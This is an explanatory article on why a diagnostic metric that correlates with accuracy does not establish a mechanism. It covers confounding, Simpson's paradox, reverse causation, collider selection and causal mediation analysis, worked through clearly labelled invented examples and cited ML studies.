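# When a diagnostic metric tracks accuracy: correlation, mechanism and causal claims in machine learning research

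## What is a diagnostic metric, and what does a mechanism claim assert?

A diagnostic metric is a quantity that researchers compute from a model's internals, training or outputs and offer as a sign of how a method works. They use it alongside performance measures such as accuracy, the percentage of test items a model gets right, to try to explain why the model did as well as it did.

*Training Deep Visual Networks Beyond Loss and Accuracy* (2026) lists several familiar diagnostic metrics. Some compare activations, the intermediate numbers a network produces as it processes an input, between layers or between copies of the network saved during training. Sharpness measures how steeply the training error curves around the parameters the network has reached. Neural collapse is a regular arrangement that activations in the second-to-last layer approach late in training. The gradient noise scale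 measures how noisy the training updates are.

Papers tend to introduce new metrics in the same way. A group develops a method and finds that it raises accuracy. The group then defines a new internal metric, usually one that fits its hunch about why the method helps, and finds that the metric correlates with accuracy over a set of training runs. The group concludes with a mechanism claim, which is the claim that a method improves accuracy by changing the property that the metric measures. The claim may well be true, but the group could have found the same results if it were false.

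Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, objected that machine learning papers often present speculation as explanation, and that readers then take it as established. One of their examples was batch normalization, a technique that rescales activations inside a network during training. Its inventors credited its success to a reduction in "internal covariate shift", roughly a change in the distribution of hidden activations as training proceeds, but did not specify how to measure that change. Other researchers later repeated this explanation as well known. A diagnostic metric partly solves this problem, because other people can check a claim about a number. But researchers usually check a correlation, which tests a different claim from the proposed explanation.

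### An invented example

Suppose a group compares a new training method with a baseline, the standard way of training, and runs each four times. The group also defines an "alignment score" S, which it computes from the network's activations. Here are the eight runs, all of them made up:

| Training | S | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.35 | 69 |
| Baseline | 0.35 | 71 |
| Baseline | 0.45 | 69 |
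| Baseline | 0.45 | 71 |
| Method | 0.55 | 75 |
| Method | 0.55 | 77 |
| Method | 0.65 | 75 |
| Method | 0.65 | 77 |

The baseline runs average 70% and the method runs 76%, a gain of six points. Average S goes from 0.40 to 0.60.

The correlation coefficient r summarizes how closely two quantities follow a straight line. It is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising line, −1 when they lie on a falling one, and 0 when there is no linear trend. Write Y for accuracy, and S̄ and Ȳ for the two averages. Then

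r = Σ(S − S̄)(Y − Ȳ) / √[Σ(S − S̄)² × Σ(Y − Ȳ)²]

For these runs the averages are 0.5 and 73. The products in the numerator add up to 2.4, and the two sums of squares are 0.1 and 80. The pooled correlation, calculated over all runs together, is therefore r = 2.4/√(0.1 × 80), or about 0.85.

A correlation of 0.85 would pass for strong evidence in a real paper. *Projection-Volume Fidelity Divergence* (2026), on reconstructing three-dimensional scans from a small number of X-ray views, reports r = 0.75 between two structural diagnostics and the severity of a training problem. That figure covers 18 combinations of method and scanned object, with the runs of one method, LADES, clustered at the healthy end. The paper recommends the diagnostics only as indicators of training health. The invented group makes a stronger claim, that the method improves accuracy by increasing alignment, even though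 accuracy does not rise with S within either set of four runs.

### Seeing S and setting S

A causal graph is a drawing in which an arrow from A to B means that changing A can change B directly. Let M stand for the training method. The group has this graph in mind:

M → S → Y

Here S is a mediator, a variable through which a cause has some or all of its effect. But there is another graph to consider:

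S ← M → Y

Now the method, M, raises both S and accuracy, Y, by separate routes. M is a confounder of S and Y because it affects both, so they move together without either causing the other.

To see how little the data can do to separate these graphs, it helps to write each one out as a structural causal model. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define such a model by its variables, some background factors with a probability distribution over them, and a function for each variable that fixes its value from the others and the background. Let M be 0 for the baseline and 1 for the method. Let e be a background factor that comes out as −0.05 or +0.05, and u another that comes out as −1 or +1, with every combination equally likely. Both models share the equation S = 0.40 + 0.20M + e. They differ in the equation for accuracy:

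- **S as mediator:** Y = 70 + u, plus 6 if S is above 0.5.
- **M as confounder:** Y = 70 + u + 6M.

Substituting the values shows that each model yields exactly the eight runs in the table. So no statistic of those runs, including r, is evidence for one model over the other.

The models make different predictions about what would happen to accuracy if someone changed S. In standard notation, P(Y | S = s) is the distribution of accuracy among runs where S happens to equal s. P(Y | do(S = s)) is the distribution of accuracy if someone sets S to s, overriding whatever normally determines it and leaving the other equations alone. Among runs that happen to have S = 0.65, accuracy averages 76% in both models. But if someone sets S to 0.65 in baseline training, average accuracy rises from 70% to 76% in the model where S is a mediator and stays at 70% in the model where M is a confounder. Over an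 equal mix of baseline and method runs, do(S = 0.65) gives averages of 76% and 73% respectively.

The problem extends beyond this pair of models. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that, for almost all structural causal models (in a precise mathematical sense), observational data do not determine the answers to questions about interventions, and interventional data do not determine the answers to counterfactual questions. More data of the same kind does not help, but an actual intervention or outside knowledge of the causal graph does.

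These kinds of question form a hierarchy that the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced. *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy*, a two-page summary of it, pairs each level with an activity:

| Level | Activity | A question about S |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Seeing | Do runs with higher S tend to have higher accuracy? |
| Intervention | Doing | If someone raises S in baseline training and changes nothing else, does accuracy go up? |
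| Counterfactual | Imagining | One method run had S = 0.65 and reached 77%. What would that same run have reached if its S had been 0.35? |

The counterfactual question is about a single run, with the value of u that run actually had. That value must have been +1, so the answer is 71% if S is a mediator and still 77% if M is a confounder. In medicine, nobody can treat the same patient twice from the same starting point. Machine learning researchers can often repeat a training run from the same random seed, but they still need a way to change only S.

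*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies the hierarchy to interpretability research, which studies the internal workings of trained models. Suppose the activations in some layer of a language model predict whether it will refuse a request. They argue that this supports the claim that refusal can be decoded from that layer, but not the claim that the layer computes refusal. In their pilot audit of 186 claims in 50 papers, about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported.

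### Four claims in one sentence

"Our method improves accuracy by increasing alignment" sounds like one claim. Leave aside for a moment what "alignment" means and there are still four in it, or close behind it:

1. S predicts accuracy.
2. The method changes S.
3. Changing S changes accuracy.
4. The method's gain passes through S.

The claim that S predicts accuracy is about association, so a correlation is the right sort of evidence for it. Such a prediction can be useful even without a known mechanism, since a metric that needs no labeled test data could help an engineer choose between models. *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* (2026) tests metrics for this purpose on 260 trained models and six datasets. Only one metric predicted test accuracy reliably on every dataset, and even that result hid large differences between types of network and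 between training objectives.

Whether the method changes S is a causal question, but usually an easy one, because researchers choose the training method and can compare S across both versions. This experiment intervenes on M, not on S. The argument tends to go wrong here, because a researcher who has run an experiment and seen S change can easily believe that it tested the whole mechanism claim.

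*Intention Collapse* (2026) claims no more than its evidence supports. It defines several metrics on a language model's internal state just before the model produces its first word, and finds that they shift systematically with the style of prompt. It describes these findings as correlational, and adds that a causal claim would require altering the internal state directly and measuring what happens to the answers.

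Changing S changes accuracy only if there is a causal path from S to Y. In both invented models, S predicts accuracy and the method changes S, but only one model has this causal path.

The claim that the gain passes through S is stronger still, because it concerns how much of the method's effect on accuracy comes from changing S. Suppose someone raised S from 0.40 to 0.60 in baseline training and accuracy rose by one point. Then S would predict accuracy, the method would change S, and changing S would change accuracy, but five of the six points gained would still need another explanation.

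### The number and the property

S is whatever the formula returns, and the group believes it measures a property called alignment. Social scientists have long distinguished between a construct, which is a property like this that nobody can observe directly, and its operationalization, the procedure that turns it into numbers. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought this vocabulary to computer science and showed what happens when people forget the difference. For example, some American health systems chose patients for extra care using models that treated the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for need, but cost also depends on access to care. Black and white patients with similar past needs had very different past costs, and Black patients made up only 18% of those one such model selected.

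Construct validity is the extent to which a number captures the construct it is named for, and it has several parts. A measure should agree with other good measures of the same construct and should not track measures of unrelated ones. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies the same tests to benchmarks, treating a language model's capability as the construct and its test scores as fallible indicators. A measure should also predict things that the construct ought to predict. Jacobs and Wallach point out that this last part, predictive validity, mainly concerns a measure's usefulness rather than its meaning. A correlation between S and accuracy is evidence of predictive validity, but only weak evidence that S measures alignment.

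*Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (2026), a paper on metrics for systems that look up documents before answering a question, describes a hypothetical metric that depends only on how easy the question is, not on the answer. Easy questions tend to get better answers, so the metric would correlate with human ratings of answer quality, but it would give every system the same score.

A metric's name can make all this easier to miss. Lipton and Steinhardt criticize "suggestive definitions", technical terms whose everyday meaning brings in connotations that nobody has argued for. The name "alignment" makes it seem that someone has already explained what the invented group's number is and why anyone should want more of it. If the group had called the number Q7, readers who saw "our method works by increasing Q7" would ask for that explanation.

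At least two existing metrics are called alignment, and they have almost nothing in common. Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, study encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers called features. Their alignment measure is the average distance, raised to some chosen power, between the features of two views of the same image, such as two random crops, and smaller is better. An encoder that gives the same output for every image would be perfectly aligned but useless. Wang and Isola pair alignment with a second measure, uniformity, which improves as the features spread out. They also go beyond correlation by training encoders directly on the two measures, with results comparable to or better than those from the usual training objective.

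The other is the Alignment Score of Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought as a Lens*, which concerns chains of thought, the reasoning text a language model writes before its answer. They describe it as measuring how well a model's reasoning agrees with reasoning that people prefer. To compute it, they take each pair of steps in a chain and have another model estimate the probabilities that one step entails the other, contradicts it or is neutral. They convert the three probabilities into an entropy, a measure of how uncertain that judgment is:

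H = −Σ p log₂ p

They do the same for a reference chain they selected as correct and well structured. They then rescale each set of entropies to sum to one and compute a divergence D between the two sets. The score is 100 × (1 − D).

Entropy depends on the three probabilities but not on which label each belongs to. A pair of steps that the judging model rates 90% likely to be an entailment, with the rest split evenly, has the same entropy as a pair it rates 90% likely to be a contradiction. Swapping the two labels throughout a chain leaves its score unchanged, so the score does not measure whether the steps follow from one another.

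The score still correlates with performance. Across eight language models, Wang and colleagues found r = 0.88 between the average score and results on MATH, a mathematics benchmark. Using the score to choose among a model's sampled chains, rather than taking a majority vote on the answer, raised the score by about 8 points on average and accuracy by 0.57 points. With its chains chosen this way, the older model LLaMA2-13B scored 86.71, while the far stronger DeepSeek-R1 scored 86.91 with ordinary prompting on the same questions. But LLaMA2-13B answered 62% of them correctly, compared with 99% for DeepSeek-R1.

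## How can a metric track accuracy without affecting it?

The invented group's correlation of 0.85 comes entirely from the gap between its two sets of runs. In the four baseline runs, multiplying each run's two deviations from the baseline averages (0.40 and 70%) gives +0.05, −0.05, −0.05 and +0.05, which add up to zero. The four method runs deviate from their own averages in the same way. So the within-group correlation, the correlation among runs that share the same method and settings, is zero in both sets.

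The variances and the covariance (the average product of the two deviations) each split into a part between the groups and a part within them:

| | Between groups | Within groups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of S | 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0.0125 |
| Variance of accuracy | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Covariance | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |

The pooled correlation is 0.3/√(0.0125 × 10), or about 0.85. When the within-group covariance is zero, the size of the correlation depends only on the share of each variable's variance that lies between the groups. Here those shares are 80% and 90%, so the correlation is √(0.8 × 0.9), which is also about 0.85.

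That calculation does not involve alignment. If a method raises accuracy, anything else it shifts will also correlate with accuracy across the two groups. Suppose each training step takes 10 seconds in the baseline and 12 seconds with the method. All of the variance in step time lies between the groups, so its correlation with accuracy is √(1 × 0.9), or 0.95. This is higher than the correlation for S, but we wouldn't expect slowing down the baseline to improve its accuracy.

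S could still affect accuracy even though the two are uncorrelated within each group. The within-group runs do rule out a linear effect that explains the whole six-point gain, because each 0.10 increase in S would then add three points of accuracy, and the runs show no such trend. But in the previous section's model where S is a mediator, accuracy jumps only when S crosses 0.5, which never happens within a group, so these runs can't test that model.

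### Settings that move both

The training method is one of many possible confounders. Others include hyperparameters, the settings researchers choose before training, such as the learning rate or the number of layers. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) warn in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* that changing one hyperparameter can change both a measure and a network's performance on new data, even if the measure doesn't affect that performance.

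A correlation therefore depends on which settings a group tried. In *An empirical study of implicit regularization in deep offline RL*, Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022) studied agents that learn to play games from recorded play. Their metric was effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions in the last hidden layer's activations. Earlier work had found that rank and performance often collapsed together. In a narrow set of experiments on Atari games, with one algorithm and a few learning rates, Gulcehre and colleagues also found that higher rank went with better play. The relationship disappeared when they added more kinds of model and more settings.

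Some settings changed the rank a great deal. Switching the activation function from ReLU to tanh raised it by about 67 on average, while cutting the learning rate tenfold lowered it by about 54. Among ReLU networks alone, rank still correlated strongly with performance. But Gulcehre and colleagues attribute the collapse of both late in training to "dead" units, which output zero whatever the input. Nobody chose dead units as a setting, so they would not appear in a list of hyperparameters.

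Training time can do the same. In that study, rank and performance tended to rise together in the middle of training and sometimes fell together later. Anyone who pools checkpoints from one run risks finding a correlation that exists only because both quantities change over training.

Model size can also affect a metric directly through the way it is calculated. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis holds that networks come to represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they grow, even when some learn from images and others from text. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two ways that size can raise the similarity scores used as evidence. Linear CKA, a popular similarity score, is higher for wider networks even when their activations are unrelated. Researchers also tend to report the best match over all pairs of layers, which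 gives deeper networks more chances at a high score.

To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled which text went with which image and recomputed the whole score, including the search for the best match. They used the shuffled results to set a new zero point. The correlation between linear CKA and the language models' capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for a second score, which measures the share of nearest neighbors two networks agree on, stayed near 0.85. That score's chance level is k/(n − 1) for k neighbors and n items, or about 0.01 with their 10 neighbors and 1,024 items, however wide the networks are.

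### When pooling reverses the sign

Pooling can also turn a correlation upside down. Suppose the invented group computes a second metric, a "sparsity score" V, on the same eight runs. Each row here stands for two identical runs:

| Training | V | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.60 | 69 |
| Baseline | 0.70 | 71 |
| Method | 0.30 | 75 |
| Method | 0.40 | 77 |

Within each group, V and accuracy have a correlation of 1. But the method lowers V while raising accuracy. The between-group covariance is −0.45 and the within-group covariance is +0.05, so the total is −0.40. The variances of V and accuracy are 0.025 and 10, so the pooled correlation is −0.40/√(0.025 × 10) = −0.80. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox.

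In *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?*, Idris, Mitra and Eiselen (2026) trained language models to pick out names in one African language, tested them in another, and examined whether a similarity metric for the two languages predicted the score. The correlation was positive within each of the three models, between 0.37 and 0.60, but it was −0.18 over all 396 combinations of language pair and model. AfriBERTa had the highest average similarity and the lowest average score, and this difference between models outweighed the positive correlations within them.

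Differences in depth can have the same effect. *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest* (Martin and Mahoney, 2021) studied two metrics computed from a network's weights alone. In one set of 54 image classifiers, each metric's trend with test accuracy among networks of the same depth reversed when networks of different depths were pooled. A few unusual training runs may also be enough to reverse a trend. In *Evaluating natural language processing models with generalization metrics* (2022), the overall trend between weight-based metrics and translation quality was the opposite of the trends within groups when the sample included models trained with extremely high learning rates.

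The relevant correlation depends on the decision. Someone who has already chosen AfriBERTa and needs a source language should use the correlation within AfriBERTa. That correlation would mislead someone choosing between the three models, because the models with higher similarity were not better. Neither correlation measures the effect of changing the similarity on accuracy.

### When the outcome changes the metric

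Coding agents are language models that edit and test software over many steps. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) reports that failed attempts by two such agents were 12.6% to 82.5% longer than successful ones, and suggests that monitoring or early stopping could reduce wasted computation. The difference in length has several possible explanations, so it does not show that long runs cause failure.

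Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, studied 19 agents on the same 500 tasks. Failed runs were longer for every agent, but every agent also took more steps on harder tasks. When they compared runs on the same task, using the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others did not, the successful runs were longer, averaging 44.0 steps against 39.6 for failed runs.

That comparison holds the task fixed but not the agent. The successes on any one task come disproportionately from stronger agents, which may take more steps for other reasons, so longer runs may not help either. Holding both the task and the agent fixed would require several runs of each agent on the same task, and the dataset has only one.

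Failure can also directly make a run longer. This is reverse causation, because the outcome affects the metric. An agent that fixes the bug can submit its work and stop, while one that is stuck may continue until it runs out of budget. In *SWE-smith* (2025), more than half of one agent's unresolved runs ended at a cost or step limit.

The same thing can happen during training. With cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, the gradient on the correct class's score has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the network assigns to that class. This size is 0.5 when p is 0.5 and 0.01 when p is 0.99. Confident correct answers therefore make the gradients small, so small gradients will tend to go with high training accuracy.

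Reverse causation also fits the invented runs. If accuracy follows the same equation as in the confounder model, but S = 0.40 + e, plus 0.20 if Y is above 73, the result is the same eight runs. Setting S would again have no effect on accuracy.

### Runs that never reach the analysis

A collider is a variable with two or more causes in a causal graph. Selecting cases by the value of a collider can make its causes correlate even when they are independent. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, gives the standard example of two unrelated diseases, which can become negatively correlated among hospital patients. A patient without one of the diseases must be in hospital for some other reason, which could be the other disease.

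Researchers who analyze only the runs that converged, meaning those whose training loss settled at a low value, may create the same problem. Suppose accuracy depends only on a lucky or unlucky random starting point, and that a run fails to converge when an unlucky start coincides with high S. Four kinds of run are equally common:

| Start | S | Accuracy (%) | Converges? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucky | Low | 76 | Yes |
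| Lucky | High | 76 | Yes |
| Unlucky | Low | 70 | Yes |
| Unlucky | High | 70 | No |

Over all four, the correlation between S and accuracy is zero. If we drop the runs that did not converge, it rises to 0.5, because the only high-S runs left are the lucky ones. High S now looks like a sign of a good model, even though it makes training less reliable in this example.

Selection can create a similarly misleading correlation in public collections of models. If developers release a model when it is either very accurate or very small, the smaller released models will tend to be less accurate, even if size and accuracy are unrelated among all the models they trained. *W as the Edge of a Wedge* (2024), a paper on correlations in quantum physics, notes that selection can also hide a real correlation.

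### Metrics with the outcome inside

Some metrics correlate with accuracy because they are calculated using which answers are correct. One example is a model's average confidence on the questions it answers correctly. Suppose 60 of 100 questions are easy and 40 are hard, and two models both have a confidence of 0.9 on every easy question and 0.6 on every hard one. The first gets only the easy questions right, so its score is 0.90. The second also gets 20 hard ones right, so its score is (60 × 0.9 + 20 × 0.6)/80, or 0.825. The more accurate model scores lower even though both have the same confidence on every question.

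The overlap between a metric and accuracy can be harder to spot. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (Bentham, Stringham and Marasović, 2024) examines a metric meant to show whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. The metric is the share of multiple-choice questions on which the model gives the same answer with and without written reasoning. A high share counts as unfaithful because it suggests the model didn't need the reasoning. Weak models complicate this because they often favor one letter regardless of the question, so Bentham and colleagues divided the metric by the share of questions on which the model picks the same letter after the options are shuffled.

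The correction made the score depend on accuracy. On questions with four options, a model that always knows the answer gives the same answer both times, and after shuffling, the right answer keeps its letter a quarter of the time, so the model scores 1/0.25 = 4. A model that always picks A scores 1/1 = 1, and one that guesses at random scores 0.25/0.25 = 1. The corrected score would therefore separate models that know the answers from models that don't even if nobody looked at their reasoning. Across models and benchmarks, the correction raised the R² between the score and accuracy from 0.025 to 0.74.

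It is useful to check whether a metric detects what it is meant to detect any better than the outcome itself does. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) made this comparison on chains of thought that people had labeled as faithful or unfaithful. It scored each detector by AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Knowing only whether the final answer was wrong gave 0.696, which matched or beat every metric built for the purpose, though a language model acting as judge reached 0.782. Among wrong answers, where most of the unfaithful reasoning was, none of those metrics did detectably better than chance.

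### What adjustment can and cannot remove

Stratification means dividing the runs into groups that share a value of the suspected confounder and comparing the metric with the outcome within each group, as in the calculation at the start of this section. Partial correlation also adjusts for the confounder, but it gives a single number and works for continuous confounders too. Tan, García-Redondo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limitations of Fractal Dimension as a Measure of Generalization*, define it using residuals, the parts of a variable that a regression leaves unexplained. It is the correlation between the residuals from regressing the metric on the confounder and those from regressing the outcome on the confounder.

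With a single confounder and ordinary linear correlations, this is the same as

r(S,Y given M) = [r(S,Y) − r(S,M) × r(M,Y)] / √[(1 − r(S,M)²)(1 − r(M,Y)²)]

In the invented runs, r(S,M) is √0.8 and r(M,Y) is √0.9. The product, about 0.85, equals the pooled correlation between S and Y, so their partial correlation controlling for M is zero. For V, the partial correlation is 1.

Tan and colleagues studied a metric that describes how intricate a path a network's parameters trace late in training. They compared it with the generalization gap, the difference between performance on training data and on new data. For a small network that reads handwritten digits, the rank correlation between the two was 0.67. After they adjusted for learning rate, it was still 0.63 at the smallest of six batch sizes (the number of examples in each training update), but between −0.08 and 0.22 at the other five.

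Adjustment can also reveal a relationship. *Structure, Association, and Decision Value* (2026), on language models for African languages, reports one metric whose correlation with its target fell from 0.296 to 0.061 after controlling for language, and another whose correlation went from −0.009 to −0.127. Choosing between them by pooled correlation would have favored the first metric, even though the second has the stronger correlation after adjustment.

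Both techniques remove only the influence of variables the researcher has measured. Suppose some of the random seeds in the invented example put easy examples early in training, and this raised both V and accuracy. The partial correlation between V and accuracy, given the method, would still be 1, but raising V directly might not change accuracy.

Adjusting for a poorly measured confounder leaves some confounding in place. For example, a researcher studying coding agents might use the size of the correct fix to adjust for task difficulty. But Mehtiyev and Assunção found 12 tasks that none of the 19 agents solved, even though each needed changes of ten lines or fewer in a single file. Adjusting for fix size would treat these tasks as easy.

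Adjusting for every available variable can make the estimate worse. Adjusting for a collider creates the same bias as selecting on one, and *A survey on bias in machine learning research* (2023) advises controlling for confounders but not for colliders. Adjusting for a mediator can hide a real effect. Suppose S raises accuracy by making it easier for the network to separate the classes. Accuracy is 70% in runs with poor separation and 78% in runs with good separation. Separation is good in one of four runs with low S and three of four with high S. Average accuracy is then 72% with low S and 76% with high S, so raising S increases accuracy by four points. Among runs with equally good separation, though, accuracy doesn't vary with S, so an analysis that controlled for separation would find no effect. If some other factor affected both separation and accuracy, the adjustment could also add a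 new bias.

The same eight runs could also have arisen if separation were a confounder that raised both S and accuracy. The adjustment would then be correct, and the four points would be spurious.

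## If the method moves the metric and the metric tracks accuracy, is that a causal chain?

Psychologists have a standard technique, mediation analysis, for claims like the invented group's. They use it when they have randomly assigned people to a treatment, seen a change in behavior, and want to know whether the treatment worked by changing some mental state. It splits the treatment's total effect into an indirect effect, which passes through the proposed mediator, and a direct effect, which covers every other route. Here the treatment, T, is the training method, with T = 0 for the baseline and T = 1 for the new method.

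Baron and Kenny (1986), in *The Moderator-Mediator Variable Distinction in Social Psychological Research*, set out the version that most researchers learned. It uses three regressions:

S = i₁ + aT + error

Y = i₂ + cT + error

Y = i₃ + c′T + bS + error

The coefficient a is the method's effect on S, and c is its total effect on accuracy. The coefficient b is the slope of accuracy on S among runs that share a method, and c′ is the gain that remains once S is in the equation. Fitting all three equations to the same runs gives c = c′ + ab, so the product ab estimates the indirect effect. Baron and Kenny asked for a, b and c to differ from zero in the predicted direction, and for c′ to be smaller than c. If c′ is zero, they call the mediation perfect.

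Baron and Kenny's method for testing mediation became widely used. *Establishing a causal chain* (Spencer, Zanna and Fong, 2005) described the typical leading paper in social psychology as a study or two showing that A leads to C, followed by a Baron and Kenny analysis showing that it does so through B. A machine learning paper has much the same structure when it reports that a method improves accuracy and shifts a metric, and that the metric correlates with accuracy, though it usually omits the regressions.

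### A metric with no effect can pass

Suppose each training run has some trait U that nobody records, such as how favorable its random starting point was. U has mean 0 and variance 1. The runs follow these equations, where e is unrelated noise with a standard deviation of 0.05:

S = 0.4 + 0.2T + 0.05U + e

Y = 70 + 6T + U

S does not appear in the equation for accuracy, so changing S directly would not change accuracy. But U raises both. Among runs with the same method, the covariance of S and Y is 0.05 and the variance of S is 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005, so the slope b is 0.05/0.005 = 10 points per unit of S. The method raises S by a = 0.2, so ab is 2, and c′ is 4.

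The group would report that a third of its six-point gain passes through alignment, even though none of it does. With 400 runs, 200 per method, the standard error of ab would be about 0.12, so the result would pass any ordinary significance test.

This example satisfies both of Baron and Kenny's stated assumptions, that the researcher measures the mediator without error and that the outcome does not cause the mediator. The problem is ordinary confounding between the metric and accuracy among runs that share a method, which a fair comparison of the methods does not remove.

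A metric that is only a rescaling of accuracy can do even better in this analysis. Let S = (Y − 58)/30, so that it averages 0.4 in baseline runs and 0.6 in method runs, as before. The regression then gives b = 30, ab = 6 and c′ = 0, which is perfect mediation. Computing S from Y breaks the assumption that the outcome does not cause the mediator, but the three regressions would not reveal this.

A real mediator can also fail a mediation test because it is measured poorly. Baron and Kenny warned that measurement error in the mediator tends to shrink its estimated effect and inflate the estimated direct effect, and diagnostic metrics are often noisy estimates of the properties they are named after.

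### Defining the effects without a regression

The regressions supply a number but do not define what it is meant to estimate. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, gave definitions that work for any model, including ones where effects are not straight lines. Write S(t) for the value S would take in a given run under method t, and Y(t, s) for the accuracy that run would reach under method t with S set to s. Then, for each run:

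- **Total effect:** Y(1, S(1)) − Y(0, S(0))
- **Indirect effect:** δ(t) = Y(t, S(1)) − Y(t, S(0))
- **Direct effect:** ζ(t) = Y(1, S(t)) − Y(0, S(t))

The indirect effect δ(0) is what the run would gain if the researcher kept baseline training but gave S the value it would have had under the new method. In the example with U, Y(t, s) = 70 + 6t + U does not depend on s, so the indirect effect is 0 and the direct effect is 6.

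Pearl calls these effects "natural" because S takes the value it would naturally have had under one method or the other. For a controlled direct effect, we instead fix S at one chosen level for every run. There is no controlled indirect effect, since holding variables constant can't block the direct route.

The distinction matters when the method and the mediator work together. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when on a certain drug, and for whom the drug works only alongside aspirin. Starting from no treatment, adding either the drug or the aspirin alone does nothing, so the natural direct effect, ζ(0), and the indirect effect, δ(0), are both zero. The patient recovers when treated, but taking away either the drug or the aspirin then removes the whole benefit. In general, the total effect equals both δ(0) + ζ(1) and δ(1) + ζ(0). For this patient, the share of the benefit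 that passes through aspirin is 0% by the first sum and 100% by the second.

A claim that "most of the gain comes from S" could be ambiguous in the same way if high S helps only in networks trained with the new method. The plain product ab can't be used to detect this, because the regression behind it assumes that δ(0) and δ(1) are equal on average. Researchers can relax that assumption by adding a T × S term to the regression.

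### What randomizing the method leaves open

Nobody ever observes Y(1, S(0)), the accuracy of a run that has the new method but the S it would have had under the baseline. To estimate its average from ordinary runs, a researcher needs an identification assumption, which is a condition that must hold for data to determine a causal effect. Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, proved that the following one is enough. They call it sequential ignorability. X stands for traits of a run that are fixed before the method is applied, and ⊥ means "is statistically independent of":

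{Y(t′, s), S(t)} ⊥ T | X = x

Y(t′, s) ⊥ S(t) | T = t, X = x

Both lines must hold for every combination of t, t′, s and x. This means that the method must be as good as randomly assigned among runs with the same X, and S must be as good as randomly assigned among runs with the same X and the same method. Each method and each value of S must also have some chance of occurring at every x.

Flipping a coin to decide which runs get the new method satisfies the line about T. The differences in average S and average accuracy, 0.2 and 6, are then unbiased estimates of the method's causal effects. But the slope b compares runs that have the same method, and S was not randomized among those runs. In the example, a baseline run whose S is 0.1 above average has a U one unit above average, and its extra point of accuracy comes from U. *A General Approach to Causal Mediation Analysis* (Imai, Keele and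 Tingley, 2010) stresses that the part of the assumption about the mediator can fail even in a perfectly randomized experiment, and that the observed data cannot directly test it.

If the group had recorded U before training, it could have included U in X and found that b was zero. But X can contain only variables that the method cannot have changed. Suppose the new method makes training more stable, and stability raises both S and accuracy. Imai, Keele and Yamamoto point out that recording stability would not be enough, because using it to identify the indirect effect requires a further assumption, such as that the direct effect doesn't depend on the value of S. New training methods usually change many things at once, so confounders that the method itself affects are likely to be common in machine learning.

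The original eight runs violate the requirement that each value of S can occur under each method, because the two groups' values of S never overlap. The three regressions would attribute none of the gain in those runs to S, even if accuracy jumps at S = 0.5 and the whole gain passes through S. The regression fills the gap between the groups with a straight line, which is wrong if accuracy jumps there.

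*Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms* (Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto, 2013) examines what an experiment that randomizes only the treatment can show without assumptions about the mediator. When the mediator and outcome each take only two values, the range of average indirect effects compatible with the data always includes zero, so the experiment cannot establish even whether the indirect effect is positive or negative.

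### How large would the hidden confounder have to be?

Since the data can't test the assumption, Imai, Keele and Yamamoto recommend a sensitivity analysis, which measures how badly the assumption would have to fail before the conclusion changed. Let ρ be the correlation between the error in the equation for S and the error in the equation that predicts accuracy from T and S. Sequential ignorability implies that ρ is zero. A hidden trait that pushes S and accuracy in the same direction makes it positive. For any assumed ρ, the average indirect effect is

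(aσ_Y/σ_S) × [r − ρ√((1 − r²)/(1 − ρ²))]

Here σ_Y and σ_S are the within-group standard deviations of accuracy and S, and r is their within-group correlation. In the example σ_Y is 1, σ_S is √0.005 or about 0.071, and r is about 0.71. The results are:

| Assumed ρ | Indirect effect (points) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 |
| 0.3 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 0.71 | 0 |
| 0.9 | −2.1 |

The true ρ is 0.71, which gives the correct answer of zero, but the group cannot determine ρ from its data.

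The invented group might instead compare its threshold with those from other studies. Imai, Keele and Yamamoto reanalyzed an experiment in which 136 students watched one of two news reports about a Ku Klux Klan rally, framed around either free speech or public order. The public order report seemed to lower tolerance for the Klan by making order feel more important. This indirect effect would fall to zero at a ρ of −0.68, and they called the finding "relatively robust". In a trial of job-search workshops for unemployed people, Imai, Keele and Tingley found that the estimated effect on depression through greater confidence would fall to zero at −0.165 or −0.245, depending on the treatment condition, and judged that result much more sensitive. Compared with these values, the invented group's 0.71 looks robust, even though its metric has no effect on accuracy.

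In this simple linear setting, the indirect effect is zero exactly when ρ equals r, so the threshold is just the within-group correlation. A confounder can produce a high correlation as easily as a cause can. If the noise in S had a standard deviation of 0.01 instead of 0.05, S would track U more closely. The group would then credit S with 3.8 of the six points, and its threshold would rise to 0.98.

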